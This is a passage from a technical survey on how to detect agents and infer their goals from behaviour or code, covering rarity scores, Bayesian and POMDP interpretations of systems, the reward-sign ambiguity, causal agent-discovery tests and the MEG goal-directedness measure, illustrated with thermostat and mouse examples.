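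### Counting the random policies that do as well

A simpler form of g fixes the beliefs in advance, which avoids this difficulty. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for reading a person's goals out of an AI system's learned model, adapts it from Kosoy's later work:

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy has at least as much expected utility U as π].

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the candidate, the candidate's rarity is 10 bits. This measure requires choosing how to draw the random policies. If each extra bit of complexity halves a policy's probability of being drawn, rarity is roughly the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as the candidate, and the two forms of g nearly agree.

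Measuring rarity doesn't require a model of how agents make mistakes. The woman who takes the same wrong turn every evening still gets home, though a few minutes late, and almost no random sequence of turns would get her there. The wrong turn lowers her score slightly, because a few more random policies do as well as she does. The backwards thermostat scores zero for the goal of staying near 2.5 degrees, because it moves away from 2.5 as fast as it can for ten steps, and every other policy does at least as well.

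A high rarity means little if we can choose the goal after watching the behaviour. To correct for this, we subtract the goal's description length, K(U), from the rarity to get a net score. For any one goal U, at most a fraction 2^−(x + K(U)) of random policies have a rarity of x + K(U) bits or more. The weights 2^−K(U) add up to at most 1 over all goals, so at most a fraction 2^−x of random policies have a net score of x bits or more on even one goal. Fewer than one random policy in a thousand therefore has a net score of 10 bits or more, even if we search every possible goal. Statisticians make a similar correction when they test many hypotheses on the same data.

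The net score also leads to a formula for inferring which goal the candidate has. *Finding Goals in the World Model* gives each goal a probability proportional to

2^(g(π | U) − K(U)).

The factor 2^−K(U) is a prior that favours simple goals. The factor 2^g acts as a likelihood, based on the assumption that the person is probably good at getting what she wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model* argues that the formula would explain a person's irrational habits by lowering her g instead of adding odd exceptions to her goal. It also acknowledges that an exponential likelihood favours perfection too strongly. A better likelihood would rise with g at first and then fall, because people are intelligent but far from perfect.

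Kosoy is optimistic that something like this formula is correct, but describes the version she presented as her best guess after thinking for a short time. She wants theorems to support it. One would show that if an agent has a very high g, we can infer its utility function almost unambiguously in the long run. Another would concern a helper that infers an agent's goal and then pursues it with better information, as a navigation system might for the woman on her way home. It would show that in the long run the agent does better with the helper than it could alone.

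Kosoy had earlier conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has an essentially unique goal, and she contrasted this with Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. She later said that her formal statement was probably false, although some variant might hold. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection therefore still has no proven answer.

The calculation also depends on the environments in which the policies are compared. *Finding Goals in the World Model* considers using the observer's current beliefs about the world, but then a candidate about to be hit by a bus would look no more capable than a random policy, because nothing it does can help. Starting the comparison at the beginning of the candidate's life seems odd, and it may be hard to say when that life began. A prior over all environments, weighted by simplicity, would mostly test the candidate in extremely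 simple worlds unrelated to its own.

### The thermostat's four bits

In the thermostat world, we can count the random policies. The controller encounters four temperatures, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose we choose a random policy by tossing a fair coin once for each temperature to decide whether to heat or cool there, giving 16 equally likely policies. The goal is to minimize the total distance from 2.5 degrees over the ten steps.

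Only one of the 16 combinations matches the thermostat. A policy that cools at 0 never gets above freezing, one that cools at 1 alternates between 0 and 1, and one that cools at 2 alternates between 1 and 2. A policy that heats at 3 overshoots to 4. The rarity is therefore log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the goal is one of four equally simple targets (1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5), it takes 2 bits to state, which leaves a net score of 2 bits.

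The table compares this goal with three others. The third is a constant utility, under which every outcome is equally good, and the fourth rewards the controller only for producing the thermostat's four actions. The lengths exclude the few bits needed to specify the type of goal, since we can assume that number is the same for all of them.

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well | Rarity | Length of goal | Net score | Relative weight |
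| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay close to 2.5 | 1 in 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stay close to 1.5 | 3 in 16 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Constant utility | 16 in 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the thermostat's actions | 1 in 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The sensible goal gets four times the weight of the constant utility, which is very simple but which everything satisfies. It also gets four times the weight of the copying goal, which is just as hard to satisfy but takes twice as long to state. If these were the only four possibilities, staying close to 2.5 would have a probability of 55%. Two bits is weak evidence, though, because up to one random policy in four could have a net score that high on some goal.

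Watching for longer doesn't change these numbers. No new temperatures occur, so the same one of the 16 combinations still matches the thermostat after a thousand steps. By contrast, in the Bayesian comparison with free heating probabilities, those thousand steps raised the posterior for "agent" above 0.99.

The remaining 2 bits depend on how we draw the random policies, much as the Bayesian result depended on the device class. Suppose we instead draw them uniformly from the four threshold rules that we used as devices there. One rule in four matches the thermostat, so its rarity is 2 bits, and subtracting the goal's 2 bits leaves a net score of 0. The goal of staying close to 2.5 then has no more weight than the constant utility.

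The backwards thermostat shows the opposite risk. It fails at staying near 2.5, but it is perfect at making the room as cold as possible. If random policies are generated by flipping one coin for each new temperature, only one in 1,024 would cool every time for ten steps, so the thermostat's rarity for that goal is 10 bits, and each further step adds another bit. A falling stone would do equally well at getting low if it were modeled as having the options of going up or down at each height. These scores shrink to almost nothing if the language for policies includes the instruction "always do the same thing", so for very simple systems the score depends as much on the language as on the system.

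### A table with the same behaviour

Rarity and the complexity form of g both depend only on what a policy does. This is true of the complexity form because K(π) is the length of the shortest program for the policy, whatever program is actually running. If we replace a planner with a lookup table that stores the planner's answer to every possible history, neither form of g changes.

The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to object to the Turing test. His machine holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list, apparently without any intelligence of its own. Legg and Hutter reply that a machine with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

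Leike and Hutter show that a lookup table can nearly match even AIXI's score by copying AIXI's actions for the first k steps and acting arbitrarily after that. If each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, copying 90 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. But even with only two possible percepts at each step, the table needs about 10^27 entries.

An arbitrary environment program can contain a complete table, which has an entry for every history that could come through the interface. Several writers conclude that tables are no threat in practice, but their arguments, though good, apply only to tables that somebody could build. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a table is infeasible in any complex setting, and that a system relying on one can only interpolate naively when it meets unfamiliar data or a new kind of goal. Bennett's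 *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that a table can mimic skill in a fixed range of environments but fails when we add one it doesn't cover.

Whether this matters depends on why we want to find agents. If we want to know what the simulated shopkeeper is trying to achieve, we could work it out equally well from her deliberations or from a table of her movements. But the difference may matter a great deal if we want to know whether anyone in the shop could benefit from our help. A test of behaviour is then insufficient unless the right kind of behaviour guarantees something about the code that produces it.

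### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like code?

The agent-structure problem is the question of when agent-like behavior implies agent-like code. "Agent-like code" here means roughly a model of the world that improves with observation, a part that searches for actions and predicts their results, and a representation of what the agent values. A lookup table has none of these. Researchers hope to prove that any policy that performs well enough in enough different environments must have something close to this structure, unless its code is extremely long.

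All three conditions are necessary. If the environments are too similar, a simple trick may succeed in all of them, as following the left-hand wall does in every maze without loops. If we don't demand high performance, crude rules of thumb will pass. The limit on length excludes the table, which needs an entry for every sequence of observations and so grows exponentially with time. But if the limit is too strict, it will also exclude the real agents.

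The theorem would then be that the least agent-like policy that still qualifies becomes more agent-like as the required performance and the running time increase. Nobody has yet stated this precisely enough for it to be true or false, because there is no agreed way to measure how agent-like a piece of code is. Some quite different structure might also perform just as well.

There has been more progress on one component, the world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps the entropy of its surroundings as low as possible never chooses its actions at random. The theorem does not show, as was supposed, that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. The paper proves a stronger result, that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must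 have learned a model that predicts how their environment evolves. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that agents whose performance is on average only slightly below the best possible must have the predictive structure that their tasks test for, and that different tasks require different structure.

These theorems don't quite rule out the lookup table. *General agents contain world models* recovers the model from the agent's choices, so the same procedure would recover the same model from a table that makes identical choices. The table contains the information, but not necessarily in any part that we would recognize as a model when reading the code. The theorems also don't show that a capable agent must represent its goal anywhere.

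One could also look for signs of agency directly in a system's internals, without using the theorems. Xu and Rivera did this by training classifiers on the activations of neural networks, treating networks trained with sparse rewards as more goal-directed than those trained with dense ones. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that this method still relies on someone deciding that goal-directedness amounts to being trained with sparse rewards. It finds similar problems in behavioural tests and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

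That conclusion seems too strong for rarity, which is a definite number once we fix the goal, the environments and the way of drawing random policies. But measuring a policy's success can also miss an agent completely. If a program runs the thermostat's threshold rule alongside a simulated chess player whose moves never affect the heater, the policy as a whole still has a rarity of 4 bits.

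## Asking whether a consistent reading as an agent exists

The chess player went unnoticed because rarity measures only what reaches the heater. Another approach is to check whether we can consistently treat a system's internal states as beliefs about the world. A system passes if at least one reading of it, as something with beliefs and perhaps goals, fits the way its states change. The test doesn't involve comparing rival descriptions or scoring the system's success. It suits someone who has the environment program and can look up every state, though they still have to choose which part of the program to examine.

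### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines a machine as a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and input. To interpret the machine, we add an interpretation map ψ and a model κ. The map assigns each internal state y a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined outside world. The model gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that this world moves from hidden state h to h′ and sends the machine the input s.

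Suppose the machine is in state y and the input s can take it to state y′. The belief assigned to y′ must then be the one that Bayes' rule derives from the belief assigned to y:

ψ(h′ | y′) = Σ_h κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y) / Σ_h Σ_h″ κ(h″, s | h) ψ(h | y).

The numerator is the probability, under the old belief, that the world has moved to h′ and sent s. The denominator is the total probability of s over every state the world could have moved to. If the denominator is zero, s was impossible under the old belief, and the condition does not restrict what the machine does next.

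One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a counter that adds 1 when a coin lands heads and subtracts 1 when it lands tails. We can read the counter as working out which of two biased coins somebody is tossing. Suppose the first coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and let a count of n stand for odds of 2^n to 1 in favour of the first coin. At a count of 3, the odds are 8 to 1. Heads is twice as likely from the first coin, so after another head Bayes' rule gives odds of 16 to 1, which is what a count of 4 stands for.

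But the counter has many other consistent readings. If we suppose that the first coin lands heads three times in four and the second one time in four, odds of 3^n to 1 work just as well. We could also multiply all the odds by five, as if the counter had started out favouring the first coin. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the machine's dynamics alone can't determine the correct reading, though they leave open that a designer's intention or natural selection might. Consistency also doesn't depend on where the inputs really come from. If somebody is laying the coin down alternately heads and tails, the beliefs that the reading assigns to the counter are wrong but still consistent.

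The condition does rule out some interpretations. The thermostat's controller has two internal states, "on" and "off", and moves to "on" after any low temperature reading and to "off" after any high one. Suppose "on" is interpreted as odds of 9 to 1 that the house is in a cold climate, where nine in ten readings are low, rather than a warm one, where one in ten is. A second low reading should then raise the odds to 81 to 1. But the controller stays in "on", which still means 9 to 1, so the interpretation fails.

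Every machine has at least one consistent reading, because we can always imagine a world with only one possible state, where there is nothing to learn. But a rare fault can rule out every non-trivial reading. Suppose the thermostat's switch ends up in the wrong position one time in a million, whatever temperature it measures. Both "on" and "off" can then follow the same measurement from the same starting state, so both must carry the same belief, and no input can change it. Virgo and colleagues find that, for any finite machine, a non-trivial reading requires some transitions to be impossible, and the probabilities of the possible ones don't matter. By contrast, such a rare fault would hardly change the result of the Bayesian comparison of agents with devices.

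*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses a related, non-probabilistic kind of interpretation and also lets the observer choose the map. A similar freedom underlies the claim that any physical system runs any computation, but here the beliefs must at least change correctly from one step to the next.

### Adding actions and a reward

A reasoner needs goals only if it can act. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add both actions and goals by using a standard decision problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a hidden state changes in response to actions and produces sensor readings that may reveal only part of it. Each step gives a reward that depends on the hidden state and the action. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best action at any moment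 depends only on the current belief about the hidden state.

A system has a consistent interpretation as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, with a model κ that now takes the action into account. And in every internal state m, its output ω(m) must be the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)),

where π* is the optimal policy for the POMDP. The system never receives the reward. Like the hidden states, the reward belongs to the interpretation and needs to exist only mathematically. Biehl and Virgo propose to use the word "agent" for the pair of system and POMDP, so the same physical system can be part of several agents.

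They take their example from a problem published by Edward Sondik in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the hidden state is the first of two. Below 0.1188, the machine takes one action, and from there upwards it takes the other. Suppose it is at 0, and so certain of the second hidden state. The action it takes there leads to either hidden state with probability 1/2. The first of its two possible inputs then has probability 1/5 if the new state is the first and 3/5 if it is the second. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in the first state after that input should be

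(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4,

and the machine's update rule does take it from 0 to 1/4.

The thermostat also has a consistent reading as an agent. Let the hidden state be whether the room is cold or warm, and let the sensor always be right. The controller's "on" state stands for certainty that the room is cold, and its "off" state for certainty that it is warm. The reward is 1 for heating a cold room or cooling a warm one, and 0 otherwise. Each sensor reading puts the controller in the state with the correct belief, and it then takes the action with reward 1, the maximum for any step.

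Unfortunately, a wall clock also passes this test, because we can suppose that it believes in a second, invisible clock whose hands always match its own, and that it wants to show the same time. We can do this for any deterministic machine. We let the hidden world be a copy of the machine that reacts to the same inputs, and reward the machine for giving the output that matches the copy's state. According to this model, the machine's beliefs are always correct and no other output would get as much reward.

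People meet the definition only under readings as contrived as the clock's. It requires exact Bayesian updating and the best possible action, so a woman who forgets where she left her keys doesn't meet it under any sensible account of what she believes and wants. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these requirements for precision rather than realism, and that other choices would lead to other notions of an agent.

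This test handles the simulated chess player better than the rarity test did. Biehl and Virgo allow beliefs about actions that have no effect outside the machine, so we can interpret the player's states as beliefs about a game even though its moves never leave the program. To interpret it as solving a POMDP, we would also have to count the moves as its outputs.

### Beliefs and desires in one object

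McGregor and colleagues interpret only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They assume that an observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it hasn't received. To interpret the policy, the observer imagines a "teleo-environment", which receives the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step, the teleo-environment may also produce a success signal that the system can't see. The goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success.

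A teleo-environment includes both what a system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it wants. If the system's policy is optimal in a teleo-environment, McGregor and colleagues call it permissible to attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system.

After an action and an observation, the system has a new policy for the rest of time. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always attribute to the system, at that point, its old beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. The update takes into account the action, the observation, and the assumption that success has not occurred, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering.

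A hiker in trouble needs to get at least one message to her family. She sends one by radio, which she thinks has a 90% chance of working, and receives no reply. She should fire a flare next rather than radio again, because her family already has the message if the radio works, and only a flare will help if it is broken. She would do the same if she were certain that the radio was broken, even though she still thinks it has a 90% chance of working.

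Value-laden filtering attributes this certainty to the hiker. The observer can avoid this by starting from a different teleo-environment, in which success can occur only once. Every policy has the same chance of success as before, and ordinary Bayesian updating now gives permissible beliefs. The hiker keeps her nine-to-one confidence in the radio, but a second message through it no longer has any value. Her behaviour is the same on both accounts, so we can't tell from it which one describes her beliefs.

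### Doing the best one can with a poor memory

McGregor and colleagues represent limited minds by comparing a system only with policies that share its limits. A policy far from the best possible may still be the best available to a system with little memory. We can then attribute a goal to the system without assuming it is perfectly rational.

Value-laden filtering still works if the set of policies is closed under splicing. This means that if two policies in the set could both have led to the same history, the set also contains any policy that behaves like one of them up to that history and like the other from then on. A set of policies with limited memory may not be closed in this way, because remembering when to switch may take more memory than either policy uses.

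The second of their papers illustrates the problem using a driver who has no memory. He wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits, but can't tell whether he has already passed one. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit, and if he never leaves, he misses the second. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 25%, when p is 1/2. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the best he can do without memory.

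But once he has passed the first exit, he should leave at the next one, and his coin still gives him only an even chance of doing so. We can attribute the right goal to him at the start, but we can't attribute beliefs to him that update on what has happened. Something similar may be true of any forgetful person in the simulated city.

Another limitation is that the framework can't distinguish between beliefs about the same state of the world. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever having considered that the number of biscuits squared is 49, but the framework treats these as the same belief. McGregor and colleagues note that such differences seem to matter for explaining why people hesitate and make mistakes.

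### What the theorems establish

McGregor and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. They doubt that anyone can tell the two apart in this way, even in principle, because of two theorems about which policies can be uniquely optimal, meaning more likely to succeed than any other policy.

One theorem is that among all possible policies, only deterministic ones can be uniquely optimal. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

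The other theorem, which challenged the Bayesian comparison, is the "no-go" result that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some teleo-environment. The environment in the proof gives the system a 3/4 chance of success at every step until it deviates from the given policy, and no chance afterwards. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of failing n times in a row is (1/4)^n. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success, and so of never succeeding.

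Together, the theorems show that a policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and some beliefs exactly when it is deterministic. The clock, the thermostat and a deterministic chess program therefore all qualify. Without the uniqueness requirement, random policies qualify too, because every policy is optimal in an environment where actions make no difference.

The theorems assume discrete time, finitely many inputs and outputs, and a goal of succeeding at least once. More importantly, they allow any environment, even contrived ones, and compare the policy with all others. The absent-minded driver shows that the choice of comparison matters, because his random policy is uniquely optimal among policies without memory. The theorems therefore rule out any test that only checks whether some goal fits, but they leave open whether a test that also limits the complexity of the goal or the beliefs could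 work.

### The thermostat that wants the opposite

All these interpretations require the system to act as well as it can. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that requirement. They split a person's behaviour into a planner p, which contains all her skill and biases, and a reward function R. The pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π.

Requiring that a planner p produce the policy π from a reward R does not by itself constrain R, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce π whatever R is. Excluding such planners still leaves the opposite reward −R, paired with a perverse planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Both pairs produce the same policy, since (−p)(−R) = p(R).

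For example, suppose one controller for the thermostat wants the next temperature to be close to 2.5 and chooses the action with the highest reward. Another wants it to be far from 2.5 but chooses the action with the lowest reward.

| Temperature now | Action | Next temperature | Reward for being close to 2.5 | Reward for being far from 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | heat | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
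| 2 | cool | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | heat | 4 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | cool | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both controllers heat at 2 and cool at 3, and they agree at every other temperature, so moving the thermostat to a colder house would not help us tell them apart. Comparing their simplicity would not help either, because two minus signs take only a few bits to write.

Even a published paper can leave the sign of the reward unclear. When Biehl and Virgo's machine is certain of the hidden state, it takes the action with the lower number in their table of rewards, choosing −4 over −3 and 0 over 4. These choices look sensible only if the numbers are costs rather than rewards.

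A helper needs to know the sign of the reward. Suppose it takes over the heater when the temperature is 2. Heating is best if the thermostat wants the temperature close to 2.5, but scores a full point less than cooling if the thermostat wants it far away. If the helper tosses a coin to choose, it loses half a point on average in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem to this situation. If the helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the maximum possible.

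Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem with David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People still often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so the two infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone.

Requiring optimal action is an assumption of this kind, and it excludes the perverse controller. But the sign can also be reversed in the beliefs we attribute. Suppose the thermostat wants to be far from 2.5 and believes that heating lowers the temperature 99 times in 100. At 2 it heats because it expects to reach 1, and at 3 it cools because it expects to reach 4. Each time, its sensor shows that the temperature moved the other way. It accepts the new reading, as Bayes' rule requires, but its model of the heater never changes, so it makes the same mistake at the next step. This interpretation is consistent,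 and the thermostat's actions are optimal given its beliefs.

### Ranking the permissible readings

Even if many readings are permissible, we can still prefer some of them. Dennett would choose the reading that most helps us predict the system. If we have the whole program, we can instead compare the lengths of the descriptions.

This ranking removes many of the contrived readings. To state the clock's supposed beliefs, we have to describe the invisible clock in full, which takes at least as long as describing the real one. Likewise, the environment that punishes every deviation from a policy must contain that policy, so neither reading gives a shorter description, whereas the goal of winning at Go does. McGregor and colleagues consider the lack of such a ranking in their framework a crucial omission and suspect that the answer lies in the study of limited minds.

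Comparing readings with the real world would rule out more of them. Someone who has the environment program can check whether heating lowers the temperature and reject a reading that is wrong about this at every step. The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, goes further. Biehl and Virgo explain that its original form derives a system's model from its actual surroundings, so the model can't be mistaken. But that is too strict for finding people, who are often wrong about the world and act on their mistakes. A milder rule could penalize each reading for its errors, so that reading a woman as an agent who is wrong about one bus timetable would incur only a small penalty.

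Neither comparison rules out the perverse planner, because its beliefs about the heater are correct and its description is almost as short as the sensible planner's. As before, we can exclude it only by assuming that systems usually try to get what they want. Like the Bayesian comparison, a ranking by length depends on the programming language and can provide only limited evidence for agency. It is a reasonable way to choose among goals once we have assumed some competence, but a much weaker way to decide whether the system is an agent at all.

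### Is agency a fact about the system?

Dennett holds that the stockbroker's order is a real pattern that his Martians would miss. McGregor and colleagues, inspired by him, instead emphasize that the intentional stance is optional. An observer may choose whether to adopt it and, if so, which of the permissible beliefs and goals to attribute. They see the variety of permissible attributions as a strength of their approach.

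The two views are more compatible than they sound. Virgo and colleagues point out that whether a machine admits a particular reading is in principle an empirical question, because it depends on how the machine's states change. The observer chooses which reading to use, but can't make an inconsistent one consistent. How much a reading shortens the description is also a fact, at least once we have fixed the language. Dennett's pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour could be a fact of this kind, even if the Martians don't have to use it.

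The disagreement is sharper when two good readings conflict. Dennett accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about exactly what a person believes, and he could say the same about the hiker's confidence in her radio. That is harder to say about whether the thermostat, or a person, wants one thing or its opposite. Opposite readings of what the townspeople want predict the same behaviour, so either works for prediction. But someone who wants to give the townspeople what they prefer has to choose one reading, and will harm them if that reading is wrong.

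## Changing the world and watching whether behaviour adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A wall clock does not, because its gears would turn exactly as before if somebody connected them to a bell instead of its hands. The clock could still pass for an agent if the only requirement were that some goal fits what it does.

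The definition builds on Dennett's view that agents act for reasons. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with accidental success, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. They argue that the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. A single choice between left and right also gives the comparison little evidence, since no statement of a goal is shorter than the choice itself.

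### Values and mechanisms

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

The ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the square is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes a variable's value but no mechanism.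 Making the ice more slippery in every round changes a mechanism, and a mouse that plays many rounds can learn about the change.

Causal models of physical systems usually assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, countries differ in how much high land they have, but air cools with altitude in the same way in all of them. A decision rule breaks this assumption because it depends on the mechanisms that link the decision to its results, so we can search for agents by looking for such dependences.

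### From experiments to agents

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose two variables of either kind, hold all the others fixed and change only the first. If the probabilities of the second change, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair. When the cheese moves mostly to the left, a mouse that has learned of the move goes left, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. Another runs from the ice, because a mouse that slips three times in four should head away from the cheese.
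2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut off whatever lies downstream of the cause. If the mouse's square no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so the square mattered only as a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so that arrow survives.
3. Cut off whatever lies downstream of the response. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, its rule stops responding to the location of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it survives the second step and disappears in this one.
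4. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and as a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The third step rules out things that change for no purpose. A door hinge may stiffen in a damper climate, but it would do so even if nothing depended on the door.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which no human does. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows, which comes close to assuming that only agents adapt in this way. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds every decision whose consequences matter enough to the agent, but it may also report decisions where there are none.

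This test can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot share one utility, it counts them as one agent. It finds two agents in an actor-critic system, a common design for learning systems. The actor picks the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately, so neither part pursues reward, although the whole system appears to. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains this by showing when a simpler causal model, with one agent in place of several, describes the same system faithfully.

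Jørgensen and colleagues also revise the definition. They say a decision rule belongs to an agent with a given utility if it is a best response to every setting of the other mechanisms. Every rule is a best response under a constant utility, so they also require a non-trivial agent's behaviour to differ between at least two settings. Taken literally, this definition still counts the hinge as an agent with a constant utility, whereas Kenton and colleagues' third step excludes it.

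Neither version shows whether an agent is seeking something or avoiding it. A mouse that wants to avoid the cheese also changes direction when the cheese moves, so we again have to assume that it behaves optimally to tell which it is doing.

### A heater that cools

Suppose somebody rewires the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room when on and warms it when off. The controller still switches the heater on at 2 or below, so from 0 the temperature falls without end, and the controller never changes its rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude from a similar example that a finished thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different controller, such as the backwards thermostat, which would keep this room between 2 and 3. The thermostat together with its designers therefore passes the test.

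The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a policy by trial and error until it earns high rewards. Engineers usually freeze the policy afterwards. If its actions later have different effects, the policy keeps behaving as before, so it generally fails the test. The training process passes, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

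Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the processes that create them. They are right when it comes to predicting what happens when the world changes. Someone who treats the thermostat as an agent with the goal of a steady 2.5 degrees would wrongly expect it to cope with the rewired heater.

The verdict is less satisfactory as a way to find agents in a program. The program may start with the thermostat already installed, so that it contains no designers to add to the thermostat. Two identical thermostats, one built by engineers and one assembled by chance, would be classified differently. A knee reflex would count as an agent only in combination with millions of years of evolution. A frozen chess program would not count as an agent on its own, although the goal of winning predicts its moves in positions that nobody has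 seen.

The test is more useful for finding the people in the simulated city. A shopkeeper adapts within days when her customers change their habits, without a designer's help. A policy with frozen weights might also pass if it was trained in many different worlds and can use its memory of recent events to work out which one it is in. So adapting without outside help is good evidence that a system is an agent, but failing to adapt doesn't show that it has no goal.

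### Editing the program

Anyone who has an environment program can save its state, change one rule, and run the original and the edited copy from that state with the same random numbers. Any difference between the two runs is then due to the edit. A laboratory can't do this with a mouse, because it can't return the animal to exactly the state it was in. Kenton and colleagues therefore see software simulations as a promising place to automate their method.

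The candidate must be able to notice the edit. If we secretly rewire a light switch in the city, the woman who lives there will press it the old way at least once. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn over repeated rounds and measure its rule after it has finished learning, which strictly takes infinitely many rounds. In practice we have to decide how long to wait, because a candidate that hasn't adapted after an hour may still adapt after a month.

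We also have to know which edits change the effect of an action. The shorter version of the thermostat world adds 1 to the temperature if it is 2 or less and subtracts 1 otherwise. If we swap "adds" and "subtracts", we get the same program whether we meant to rewire the heater, in which case the controller failed to adapt, or to reverse the controller, in which case we haven't tested whether it adapts.

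*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects more generally that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. If the mouse can see the cheese, it adapts to the cheese's location when we treat that location as a mechanism, but merely reacts to it when we treat it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. In the second case, the procedure finds no agent. The thermostat's response to temperature also counts as a reaction because temperature is treated as an ordinary variable.

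Kenton and colleagues partly solve the problem of telling a change to a variable's value from a change to its mechanism. In a repeated game, a change to one round affects the value, while a change to every round affects the mechanism. But life in a city doesn't divide into identical rounds. The experimenter must also choose which variables to include, and a different choice can change whether a variable is identified as a decision.

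The number of experiments grows quickly too. With ten two-valued variables, there are 90 ordered pairs, each with 256 settings of the other eight variables, which makes 23,040 comparisons. With thirty variables, there are more than 200 billion. Faster methods exist, but they usually require further assumptions about the system.

### Predicting a policy from its goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids mechanism variables by returning to prediction. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing uniformly.

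To say that a system pursues a utility U is not yet to say how well. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, we therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. This maximum entropy policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. Let m stand for any of these policies. If the candidate's policy π observes o_t at step t and chooses a_t from k possible actions, then

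MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π[ Σ_t ( log m(a_t | o_t) − log(1/k) ) ].

The expectation E_π averages over the histories that the candidate's own behaviour produces. For a single decision, m gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and when β is negative, actions with lower expected utility are more likely.

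Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log probability it gives the mouse's actions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

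*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves several properties of the score:

- Adding a constant to the utility, or multiplying it by any number except zero, changes nothing.
- The score is never negative, and it is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. It can't exceed the sum of log k over all the decisions, and a policy reaches that maximum if it is the only best policy for the utility or the only worst one.
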